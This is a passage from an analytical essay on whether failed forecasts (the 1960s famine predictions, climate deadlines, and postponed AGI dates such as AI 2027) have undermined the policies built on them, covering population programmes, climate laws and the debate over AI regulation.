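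*A Matter of Fertility*, a 1969 review by Trumbo, summarizes the argument of *Famine 1975!*, a 1967 book by the brothers William and Paul Paddock. Populations in poor countries were exploding while farming stood still, so several countries would be in a food crisis by 1975. Only the United States had a history of giving wheat away, and it could not grow enough for everyone. It would therefore have to choose whom to feed, as army doctors choose which of the wounded to treat. The Paddocks placed India among the countries that could not be saved.

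Trumbo, a statistician, complained that the brothers abused statistics and assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would keep refusing to give grain away even during a world famine, but he found their central theme plausible. Ehrlich wanted the United States to adopt some form of the brothers' plan. He also thought the country should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and offered helicopters and surgical instruments to help, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

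### What happened instead

The world death rate fell. The figures below are United Nations estimates compiled by Statistics Times (2025). The last column is births minus deaths.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Births per 1,000 people | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 13.4 | 34.4 | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 10.6 | 28.7 | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 9.3 | 26.9 | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 16.1 | 0.8% |

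The world death rate rose in only one year of the 1970s, 1971, and by less than 0.1 deaths per 1,000 people. The world population would double in about 33 years at the 1968 growth rate, but would take more than 80 years at the 2025 rate.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, puts the death toll for 1970–2022 at under 9 million, compared with about 130 million in the century before. Ehrlich had predicted "hundreds of millions" of deaths in a single decade, which must mean at least 200 million. These famines killed less than a twentieth of that number over a period five times as long.

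The famine forecast seemed much more plausible in 1974 than it does now. Hathaway's *The World Food Crisis Periodic or Perpetual?*, written in 1975, reports that bad weather struck the Soviet Union, Asia and Africa together in 1972 and cut world grain output by nearly 40 million tonnes. By November 1974 prices were at record levels, and there were well-publicised warnings that millions would starve before the next harvest. High prices then led American farmers to feed 32 million tonnes less grain to their animals, and the United States nearly doubled its food aid. Hathaway, who ran a food policy institute, thought serious famine was not imminent but was still possible within a few years.

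India's harvests exceeded what the pessimists had thought possible by the widest margin. Ehrlich had quoted an expert who believed that Indian grain production, at 93–95 million tons, had reached its maximum for the next few years. Fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice helped India harvest about 108 million tonnes in 1970–71 and 121 million in 1975–76. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties but thought it was too early to judge their potential.

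Advocates of population control could not credit their programmes with preventing the famines predicted for the 1970s, in the way that Y2K officials credited their repairs with preventing computer failures. Most of the people who would have starved in 1975 had been born before 1968, and Ehrlich himself wrote that even drastic population control would take decades to work. He had also said that the famines would come whatever anyone did. Plant breeders had a much better claim to have prevented them.

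The forecasters extended or dropped their dates. In a revised edition, Ehrlich predicted mass starvation "in the 1970s and 1980s". The Paddock brothers removed the year from their book's title when they reissued it as *Time of Famines* (Paddock and Paddock, 1976).

### The bet between Ehrlich and Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. He was responding to Ehrlich's remark that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If, ten years later, the $1,000 basket cost more after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him.

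World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of each of the five metals fell. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

Unlike forecasts of AGI, the bet had a test that both sides had accepted in advance. But it tested only whether five metals would become scarcer in one decade, not whether people would starve. The result also depended on the decade chosen. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Simon would have won in only 38% of the possible ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008.

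Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider then offered to bet on 15 other trends, including temperature, fertile land per person and AIDS deaths. Simon refused because he thought most of them measured conditions rather than human welfare. He compared the offer to betting on the state of a running track instead of the athletes' times. He would have lost on 11 of the 15.

### India's sterilisation campaign

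India had run a family planning programme since 1952, long before either famine book was published. The programme became coercive during the Emergency, from June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and censored the press. In April 1976 her government announced that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate, and said states could make sterilisation compulsory.

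Officials mostly relied on pressure. They gave teachers and other public employees quotas of people to recruit for sterilisation, and withheld pay, licences or ration cards from those who refused the operation. In some places police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

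This sterilisation campaign intensified just after the record harvest of 1975–76, despite the improved food supply. Voters restrained it in March 1977, when they removed Gandhi's Congress party from power for the first time since independence. Congress won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, a northern state where the campaign had been harsh, but did well in the south, where officials had used less force. The Emergency's arrests and slum clearances had also angered people, so sterilisation can't account for the whole result.

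The new government ruled out compulsion, and sterilisations fell below 1 million the following year. The government kept the family planning programme and its clinics but renamed the programme "family welfare". Sterilisations, now mostly of women, rose again in the 1980s.

### American aid and the Mexico City reversal

American officials justified population aid mainly on economic grounds. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the United Nations that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 spent on economic growth. In 1967 Congress set aside $35 million for population programmes, and by 1984 the United States was spending more than $200 million a year on them.

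At a United Nations conference in Mexico City that August, the Reagan administration called population growth "a neutral phenomenon" and blamed poverty largely on governments that controlled their economies too tightly. Simon had been making similar arguments. The administration also announced that it would stop funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion, even if they used other donors' money to do it.

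Of the four cases, Mexico City offers the best evidence that a failed forecast can hurt a policy. The famines that Ehrlich had called certain had not come by the early 1980s, and officials openly rejected the economic theory behind the alarm. But the economics was still unsettled. In 1986 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that slower population growth would help most developing countries, though it expected a much smaller benefit than the alarmists had.

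The economic argument also had less lasting effect than the abortion rule. Congress kept funding family planning abroad, and the United States remained the largest donor for decades. Since 1984, every Democratic president has cancelled the abortion rule and every Republican one has kept or restored it, so harvests can't explain the changes. The largest cut came in 2025, more than fifty years after the famine forecasts, when the second Trump administration cancelled most family planning grants while dismantling USAID, the American aid agency.

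### China's one-child policy

China's leaders adopted the one-child limit in 1979 and 1980, hoping to raise income per person and hold the population to 1.2 billion in 2000. Song Jian, a missile scientist, had projected that the population would pass 4 billion within a century if women kept having three children each. The leaders also remembered the famine of 1959 to 1961, when about 30 million people died as a result of the Great Leap Forward. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three before the limit began.

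Enforcement peaked in 1983, when doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and about 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure from officials. From 1984 the government allowed many rural couples to have a second child if their first was a girl.

In an open letter of September 1980, China's Communist Party said that the population problem could ease within thirty years and that the country could then adopt a different policy. The thirty years ended in 2010, but the one-child limit stayed in force until January 2016. The party also kept the limit after the 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people, which was above its target.

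Chinese citizens could not vote the government out. Local officials needed to meet birth targets to advance their careers, fines brought in revenue, and the family planning bureaucracy employed hundreds of thousands of people. The leadership allowed two children in 2016 and three in 2021 because the population was ageing and the workforce had begun to shrink. A policy can therefore last more than thirty years after the forecasts that inspired it have lost credibility, but China's example is weak evidence of how long one would last where opponents can campaign, sue and vote.

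### Title X and its second justification

Title X, a programme of federal grants to family planning clinics, is the closest of the four policies to an American AI law. President Richard Nixon asked for such a programme in a 1969 message, in which he warned that there would be more than 300 million Americans by about 2000. The 2000 census counted 281 million. Nixon also argued that no woman should go without family planning because she was poor, a reason that did not depend on any forecast. Congress passed the law in 1970 with large majorities from both parties. Its stated purposes include making voluntary family planning available to everyone who wants it.

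In 1985, after the predicted famines had failed to appear, women still wanted contraception and cancer tests. Members of Congress could therefore use the second justification to defend the grants without having to defend Ehrlich's forecasts. The programme's authorisation expired that year, but Congress has continued to fund it. At its peak, around 2010, it served about 5 million people a year.

Title X also drew opposition as part of the conflict over abortion, because its grants pay for contraception and many of the clinics it funds belong to organisations that provide abortions with other money. The Reagan administration barred Title X clinics from counselling patients about abortion, and later administrations have removed and restored similar restrictions.

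In 2026 the Trump administration went further and shifted a pregnancy-prevention programme towards promoting childbearing. The programme has prevented almost 20 million unintended pregnancies (Resnick, *Trump Administration Shifts Pregnancy-Prevention Program to Promote Childbearing*, 2026). Washington's *The Trump Administration Is Overhauling Birth Control Access for the Pronatalist Movement* (2026) attributes the change to campaigners who want Americans to have more children. The government has also withheld grants from Planned Parenthood clinics (KFF, *An Update on Medicaid, Title X and Planned Parenthood*, 2026). Planned Parenthood has sued, arguing that the new rules force applicants to adopt the administration's dislike of contraceptives (Law360, *Planned Parenthood Sues Feds For Politicized Grant Priorities*). In August, providers were still fighting the changes (O'Connor, *The Next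 Front in Trump's War on Reproductive Health Care*, 2026).

The administration used its control over grants to turn Title X, a law meant to help people avoid unwanted births, towards encouraging births. It did not need Congress to repeal the law. The 1968 alarm may have had a late influence in reverse, since pronatalists argue from low birth rates much as Ehrlich argued from high ones. But abortion politics had damaged the programme long before pronatalism became influential.

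### How much damage did the failed forecast do?

The timing is evidence against the idea that population policies collapsed because the predicted famines did not come. India's campaign ended in 1977, before the early 1980s, the latest date Ehrlich gave for the famines. China's limit began at about that date and lasted another 35 years. Only the Mexico City reversal fits the timing, and opposition to abortion explains its most durable part. The bet can't explain any of these changes either, because Ehrlich did not pay until October 1990.

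The historian Matthew Connelly blames the population movement's disgrace mainly on how it treated people. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), he argues that its central error was to think that experts could know people's interests better than the people themselves. Foreign donors and officials judged programmes by the births they prevented, which made abuses easier to excuse. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, praised India's efforts in November 1976, when the forced sterilisations were near their height. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and the head of China's family planning commission, which suggests that neither the missed famines nor the abuses had yet discredited the movement there.

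Connelly also doubts that the programmes did much to reduce birth rates, because fertility fell in countries without strong programmes too. A programme in Matlab, Bangladesh, provides evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Health workers regularly visited women in some villages to offer contraceptives, and fertility there fell about 15% below the level in similar villages nearby. In his New York Times review of the book, Nicholas Kristof accepted much of its history but argued that the movement had since corrected itself, and that poor women would suffer if past abuses discredited family planning today. In 1994 governments meeting in Cairo had agreed to put women's health and rights ahead of population targets. This gave family planning abroad the kind of second justification that Title X had from the beginning.

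On this evidence, the forecast did more harm while people believed it than after it failed. Officials who expect hundreds of millions of deaths can persuade themselves that forced sterilisation is the lesser evil. Ehrlich wrote that if he was wrong, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier", but he left out the harm to anyone sterilised by force. His reasoning is safer when applied to a duty that is easy to meet, such as publishing safety plans, than to a long pause in AI development.

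A failed forecast can damage a reputation for much longer than it damages a law. Ehrlich died in March 2026. On 3 December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a scientific journal for calling him a "visionary" without mentioning his support for coercive sterilisation in India. People still mock his famine forecast after 58 years, but they are also angry about the policies he supported.

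This history shows that a law can survive the failure of a forecast used to justify it, but not how often such laws survive. The four policies are not independent tests, because they responded to the same alarm and involved many of the same experts and some of the same donors. Title X doesn't prove that a second justification is enough to save a law, because the programme also pays thousands of clinics, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for it. Supporters of California's SB 53 can offer a second justification, AI incidents that have already happened, but the law doesn't fund any group that would have a similar reason to lobby for it.

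## Have missed climate deadlines brought down climate laws?

Failed predictions of climate disaster do not appear to have caused any of the main recent retreats from climate law, although politicians have used them to argue for those retreats. In the United States, Congress cut back clean-energy tax credits in 2025, and in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. In Britain, the Conservative Party has promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The official reasons for these moves mostly concern cost and legal authority. The EPA at first also argued that earlier projections had been too pessimistic, but it dropped that argument before issuing its final rule.

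### Disaster dates, emissions paths and legal targets

People use "climate deadline" for three different things:

- A disaster date is a prediction that catastrophe will strike by a given year. It is wrong if the year passes without one.
- An emissions-path statement gives the temperature to expect if emissions follow a certain course. It is wrong only if emissions follow that course and the temperature does something else.
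- A legal target is a duty to cut emissions by a given year. A government can miss the target, but the target can't be false, because it predicts nothing.

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published a statement about emissions paths that many people soon repeated as a date for disaster. The IPCC concluded that the world was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how this became a deadline of "12 years".

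In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, first 2°C and then also 1.5°C. Scientists found that peak temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so they could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the time left. The IPCC estimated that the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C was 420 billion tonnes, which would last ten years at about 42 billion tonnes a year. For an even chance, the budget was 580 billion tonnes, or almost 14 years.

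Neither figure is a forecast of when a disaster will happen. The countdown slows if emissions fall and stops at net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. The IPCC's range ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018, but headline writers took the nearer end and wrote of 12 years to limit catastrophe. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, a remark she later described as sarcasm. Counterpoint's *Who Knows the Day and the Hour?* quotes the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, who calls such dates and temperature targets "magic numbers".

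A deadline for action can also pass without the warning behind it having been wrong. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) describes a 2017 essay in *Nature* in which seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose to new records, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The warning looks fairly accurate, at least for the 1.5°C goal.

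### How many disaster dates have passed?

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) is the best-known count of public figures' predictions of climate apocalypse. Rode and Fischbeck searched the internet for predictions, read the original texts and published the 79 they found as *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019). The dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed by the end of 2020, according to a press release from Carnegie Mellon University, where Fischbeck taught. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty. Predictions from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away.

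The 48 failures are weak evidence about the reliability of climate science. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts that fail, since nobody would be left to list the ones that came true. Internet searches also tend to find the most notorious predictions. And some famous warnings set a deadline for action. In March 2009 the future King Charles said that the world had less than 100 months to avoid irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse. That period ended in 2017, but he had predicted when collapse would become unavoidable, so the absence of a collapse by then didn't show that he was wrong.

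Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears most about the forecasts that are easiest to ridicule later. Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to make frequent short-term predictions about many climate variables and to state how sure they are. People could then learn from experience how much to trust the same forecasters about larger events.

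### Do deadlines do more harm than good?

Asayama and colleagues argue that setting a climate deadline may lead people to stop believing climate scientists, because climate damage will probably be gradual and intermittent, so the day after the deadline will look much like the day before. They add that talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian government, and that the message mostly reaches people who are already worried.

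They also expect politicians under time pressure to extend the deadline. A government could let temperatures pass 1.5°C and promise to bring them down later. Or it could use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. That would only gain time, and later generations would have to remove carbon dioxide on a huge scale. Mike Hulme, one of the five authors, later told Grist that the 1.5°C goal was dangerous because it had always been impossible, or very nearly so.

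Defenders of deadlines usually reply that they get people to act. Asayama and colleagues concede that the 12-year figure may have increased the sense of urgency, and they cite the youth climate movement as evidence. School strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency all followed the IPCC report within months. In June 2019 Britain tightened its 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. But British ministers had asked their advisers about a tougher target a week after the IPCC reported, before the large school strikes began in Britain, so they may have been responding to the report itself. Davidson and Kemp argue in *Climate catastrophe* that it is valuable to imagine the worst that climate change could do, which doesn't require naming a year.

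Neither side has measured the effect it describes. Asayama and colleagues wrote a short commentary less than a year after the IPCC report, when the 12-year deadline still had 11 years to run. Both effects could also be real, since a deadline could attract support before it passes and reduce credibility afterwards. Legislatures seldom repeal laws, so campaigners who won a permanent law before the deadline could still gain more than they lost.

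### Expired predictions in political argument

In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump called climate change a con job and cited two old predictions. He said a UN official had warned in 1989 that global warming could wipe entire nations off the map within a decade. The official, Noel Brown, had actually told the Associated Press that rising seas could destroy nations if governments did not reverse the warming trend by 2000. Trump presented Brown's deadline for action as the date of the disaster itself.

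Trump's officials did much the same when they attacked the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger people. The New Lede's *Citing climate “alarmists,” Zeldin scraps US EPA’s basis for regulating greenhouse gases* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, accusing earlier officials of trying to please "a few fear-mongering climate alarmists". The EPA's press release, *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026), said that many of the predictions used to justify the finding "did not materialize", but did not name any of them.

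The British campaign group Net Zero Watch has focused on RCP8.5, a scenario that assumes very high emissions. Its *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse* complains that researchers and journalists made this worst case look like the expected one, and says that climate modellers have now discarded it as implausible. The complaint is partly fair, and some climate scientists have made it too. But a scenario describes what would follow from certain emissions, so discarding one does not mean that a forecast failed. The group also praises the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr for criticising RCP8.5, but acknowledges that he thinks greenhouse gas emissions justify action.

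### The clean-energy tax credits

Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits in the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Ending or shortening them saves roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helps pay for tax cuts elsewhere in the law. Trump gave his reasons in an executive order three days later. He called wind and solar power expensive and unreliable, and argued that the subsidies made the country depend on supply chains controlled by foreign adversaries. He did not cite failed climate predictions as a reason.

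One of the credits that survived was for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which EPA (2025) describes as a way to reduce emissions. If members of Congress had acted because they thought climate warnings had proved false, this credit should have been among the first they repealed. Instead they made it more generous for companies that use the gas to extract oil. The oil industry supported the credit, so organised interests explain its survival better than any view about climate forecasts.

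Party control explains most of the timing. In August 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act 51 to 50, with Democratic Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. In July 2025 it passed the budget law by the same margin, with Republican Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Neither law received any votes from the other party.

### The endangerment finding

If failed predictions can bring down a regulation, the endangerment finding should have been easy to overturn, because it was a judgement about the future and the EPA could not have limited greenhouse gas emissions from cars without it. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA's head must regulate emissions from new vehicles if, in his or her judgement, they add to pollution that can reasonably be expected to harm people's health or welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the Supreme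 Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants, the EPA made the finding in 2009, and the EPA limited emissions from cars in 2010.

When EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in August 2025, it argued as an alternative ground that the 2009 projections had been "unduly pessimistic". It said that emissions and warming had followed the IPCC's more optimistic scenarios, that extreme weather had not clearly increased, and that extra carbon dioxide had helped crops more than expected. EPA relied heavily on a draft report by five researchers the Department of Energy had chosen.

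This argument had serious weaknesses. The main temperature projection, 1.8–4°C of warming by 2100, can't be checked yet. One study the EPA cited, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 older model projections with later temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. In September 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened.

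The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), dropped the scientific ground. The EPA wrote that it "does not rely on any specific critique of climate science" and that it was not using the draft report for any part of the decision. It gave three reasons instead:

- "Air pollution" in this part of the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.
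- Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of such economic and political importance, and it had not done so.
- Limits on vehicle emissions are futile because they barely affect the climate.

To support the third reason, the EPA modelled a world in which every American vehicle stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It estimated that in 2100 the temperature would be about 0.037°C lower than otherwise and the sea 1.4 centimetres lower. The same reasoning would excuse almost any single source of emissions. In 2009 the EPA had attributed 4.3% of world emissions to American vehicles, so 23 sources of that size would produce nearly all the world's emissions. Eliminating any one of them would look about equally futile. An opponent of California's SB 53 could similarly argue that the law does nothing about developers in China.

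The agency said it did not need to settle scientific questions once it had decided that it lacked authority. It may also have preferred a legal ground because a victory would last longer. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act does not cover climate change, a Democratic administration could not restore the finding by citing better science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that several of the "statutory" arguments still depend on disputing climate science. This objection best fits the futility argument, which rests on the EPA's view of how much warming matters.

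In its publicity, the EPA claimed savings of $1.3 trillion, or more than $2,400 per vehicle, but it said its legal case did not rely on the economic analysis behind these claims. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2024 the EPA found net benefits from the latest limits, while in 2026 it found net benefits from abolishing them in three of four scenarios. The 2026 analysis left out the health effects of other pollutants.

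The first Trump administration left the finding in place, although most of the predictions on Rode and Fischbeck's list had expired by the time that administration ended. The Supreme Court then narrowed agencies' powers in 2022 and 2024, in decisions that the EPA cited repeatedly, and Trump ordered a review of the finding on the first day of his second term. Congress had considered resolutions to overturn the finding but never enacted one. It did not need to, because one official had made the finding and a later one could withdraw it. The duties in SB 53 are less exposed to this kind of reversal because they don't depend on an official finding that AI is dangerous.

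The courts have yet to decide whether the withdrawal was lawful. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that health and environmental groups petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026 and that there was still no final decision in early December. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that groups also sued in June over the procedure the EPA had followed.

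On 29 July about 20 states, with several cities and environmental groups, asked the appeals court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis with a new one whose methods and data it had not disclosed when it proposed the withdrawal. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the withdrawal, quotes the motion and dismisses it as a delaying tactic. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

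### Britain's Climate Change Act

The UK Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs against it. The Act sets a 2050 emissions target and requires governments to adopt five-year limits on emissions. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. She accepted that climate change was real and did not base her case on a failed prediction, but said that the Act had added costs and red tape without reducing global emissions.

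Party competition probably mattered too. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, was well ahead of them in the polls and already campaigning against net zero. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who introduced the net-zero target, called Badenoch's promise a catastrophic mistake. The Labour government supports the Act, so repeal is unlikely before the next general election, due by August 2029.

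Scotland, which has its own climate law, is the clearest example of a missed deadline leading to a weaker law. In 2019 its parliament set a target of cutting emissions by 75% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government's official advisers said in March 2024 that Scotland could no longer credibly meet the target, and by November the parliament had replaced it with five-year limits. The Scottish National Party governed throughout, so a change of party can't explain the decision. But this was a legal target, and Scotland dropped it because emissions were falling too slowly. It kept its target of net zero by 2045.

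### Cause or excuse?

| Change | Official grounds | Role of failed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland's 2030 target dropped, 2024 | The country could not meet it | None |
| US clean-energy credits cut, 2025 | Cost, reliability and foreign supply chains | Absent from the stated grounds |
| US endangerment finding withdrawn, 2026 | No legal authority, and little effect on the climate | An alternative ground in the proposal, later dropped, but repeated in publicity |
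| Conservative promise to repeal the Climate Change Act, 2025 | Cost, and little effect on global emissions | Used by campaigners against net zero, but not central to the party's case |

Official reasons may not be the real ones, but the timing also suggests that failed predictions were not a direct cause. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its largest climate law, almost two years after 48 of the 79 predictions had expired. It began to dismantle the law three years later, after Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers. Disappointment over the most famous deadline, the "12 years" that run out in 2030, can't explain any of these decisions because that date had not yet passed.

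Failed predictions could still have had a slower effect. Decades of them may have made some voters less willing to believe climate scientists, and those voters helped elect the politicians who then acted on grounds of cost and legal authority. The official records can't show whether this happened. That would take evidence about how people's opinions change after a warning fails.

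## Do missed AGI dates turn people against AI regulation?

Opponents of AI regulation have already used postponed AGI forecasts to ridicule the people who made them, but there is little sign that this has reduced public support for regulation. Opponents' arguments against particular laws are mostly about cost, competition with China and whether existing law is enough. Evidence is mixed on whether false weather warnings make people ignore later ones. In one experiment, changing the date of an AI forecast did not change which policies people supported.

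### How opponents have used the forecasts

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He was disputing the idea of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become superintelligent. He argued that the leading models scored about the same on tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming more specialised.

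This was a reasonable argument against the forecast, because a takeoff should have produced a widening lead. But *AI 2027* had placed the takeoff in 2027, so in August 2025 Sacks could show only that the early signs were missing. He accepted that AI was improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that the situation "could change". By November he was criticizing the forecasters and their funders instead. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed AI's unpopularity on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". A forecast's funding may be a reason to check it carefully, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

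After the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, Marcus reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Krishnan had already said that the idea of imminent AGI was wrong. Marcus complained that Washington had built its AI policy around a fantasy, and that investors had built much of the economy around it too. He thought talk of imminent AGI helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. But he did not call for the repeal of any safety law, and in 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed an agency to oversee AI.

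City Journal connected the forecast to legislation more directly, describing *AI 2027* as a way to justify a "heavy-handed regulatory agenda". It also welcomed the veto of California's SB 1047 and cited an estimate that complying with existing AI rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. That range is too wide to be very informative about the true cost, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

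Hyden's September 2026 column for the R Street Institute cites other people's failed predictions, including the Mayan calendar and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". Thunberg had shared a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, so the five years were a deadline for action. Hyden then argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would end AI development in the United States, hold back new medicines and let China take the lead, objections that don't depend on what happens in 2027.

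Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, also opposes a comprehensive AI law, but his main argument doesn't depend on a missed date. He regards AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and thinks existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with each use. He is sceptical of the self-regulation that Hyden recommends, because most successful examples come from industries that pose little danger to the public. Lind claims Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as an ally, but in the post he quotes, she also supports pursuing "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

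Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the expectation of superintelligence "almost religious" and questions whether AI could outcompete people at every kind of task. He also warns that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the technology to a monopoly.

| Critic | Main target | Role of a missed or postponed date |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025 | The forecast of rapid takeoff, then the forecasters and their funders | None had passed; he argued that takeoff was not happening |
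| Marcus | The forecast, and the policy and investment based on it | Central, because the forecasters had moved their dates |
| City Journal | The forecast, and bills such as SB 1047 | None; it argued that progress was slowing |
| Hyden, for the R Street Institute | The forecasters, and the Sanders–Casar bill | Failed doomsdays that had nothing to do with AI |
| Lind | Comprehensive AI laws | None in his main argument |
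| Petti, in Reason | The safety movement's beliefs, and bans on research | None in his main argument |

Some of the people who mock the forecasts want more regulation. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that American regulators no longer function and that doomsday stories distract the press from this deadlier problem. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking about extinction at a talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx and hearing the audience laugh. Marx has dismissed such scenarios as science fiction that advertises AI companies' products and distracts from ordinary harms. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, these critics will probably feel vindicated, but they would have no reason to want weaker rules for AI companies.

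Opponents of AI regulation will have plenty of missed forecasts to cite. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each forecast as either falsified or still open, and visitors can submit predictions before their dates arrive.

### Is this alarm like earlier ones?

Supporters of AI safety laws reply that most earlier alarms about technology were different. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after one killed a lineman in 1889. Those were fears of local harm, and the danger from the wires was real. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the question and were confident it would not. AI experts have no such consensus, and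 some of the most alarming warnings come from people who build AI.

Critics also sometimes treat a call for caution as a failed prediction. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a catastrophe. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might be five to 20 years away, so his forecast can't count as missed until 2043.

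Campaigners have made some mistakes that support their critics' case. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. California's SB 53 sets its threshold a thousand times higher.

The reply also doesn't show that the warnings are true. Expert support is a good reason to investigate a warning, but distinguished scientists backed the famine forecasts of the 1960s, which failed. Todd's finding that most AI forecasters had recently underestimated progress is a better answer to the critics, though it covers test results, sales and research rather than extinction.

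### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The best evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and keep records of which were wrong. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, using a regression to control for other differences between the tornadoes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They also estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm rate over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%. The natural explanation is that people who had heard more false alarms were slower to take shelter, but the study measured casualties, not how people responded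 to warnings.

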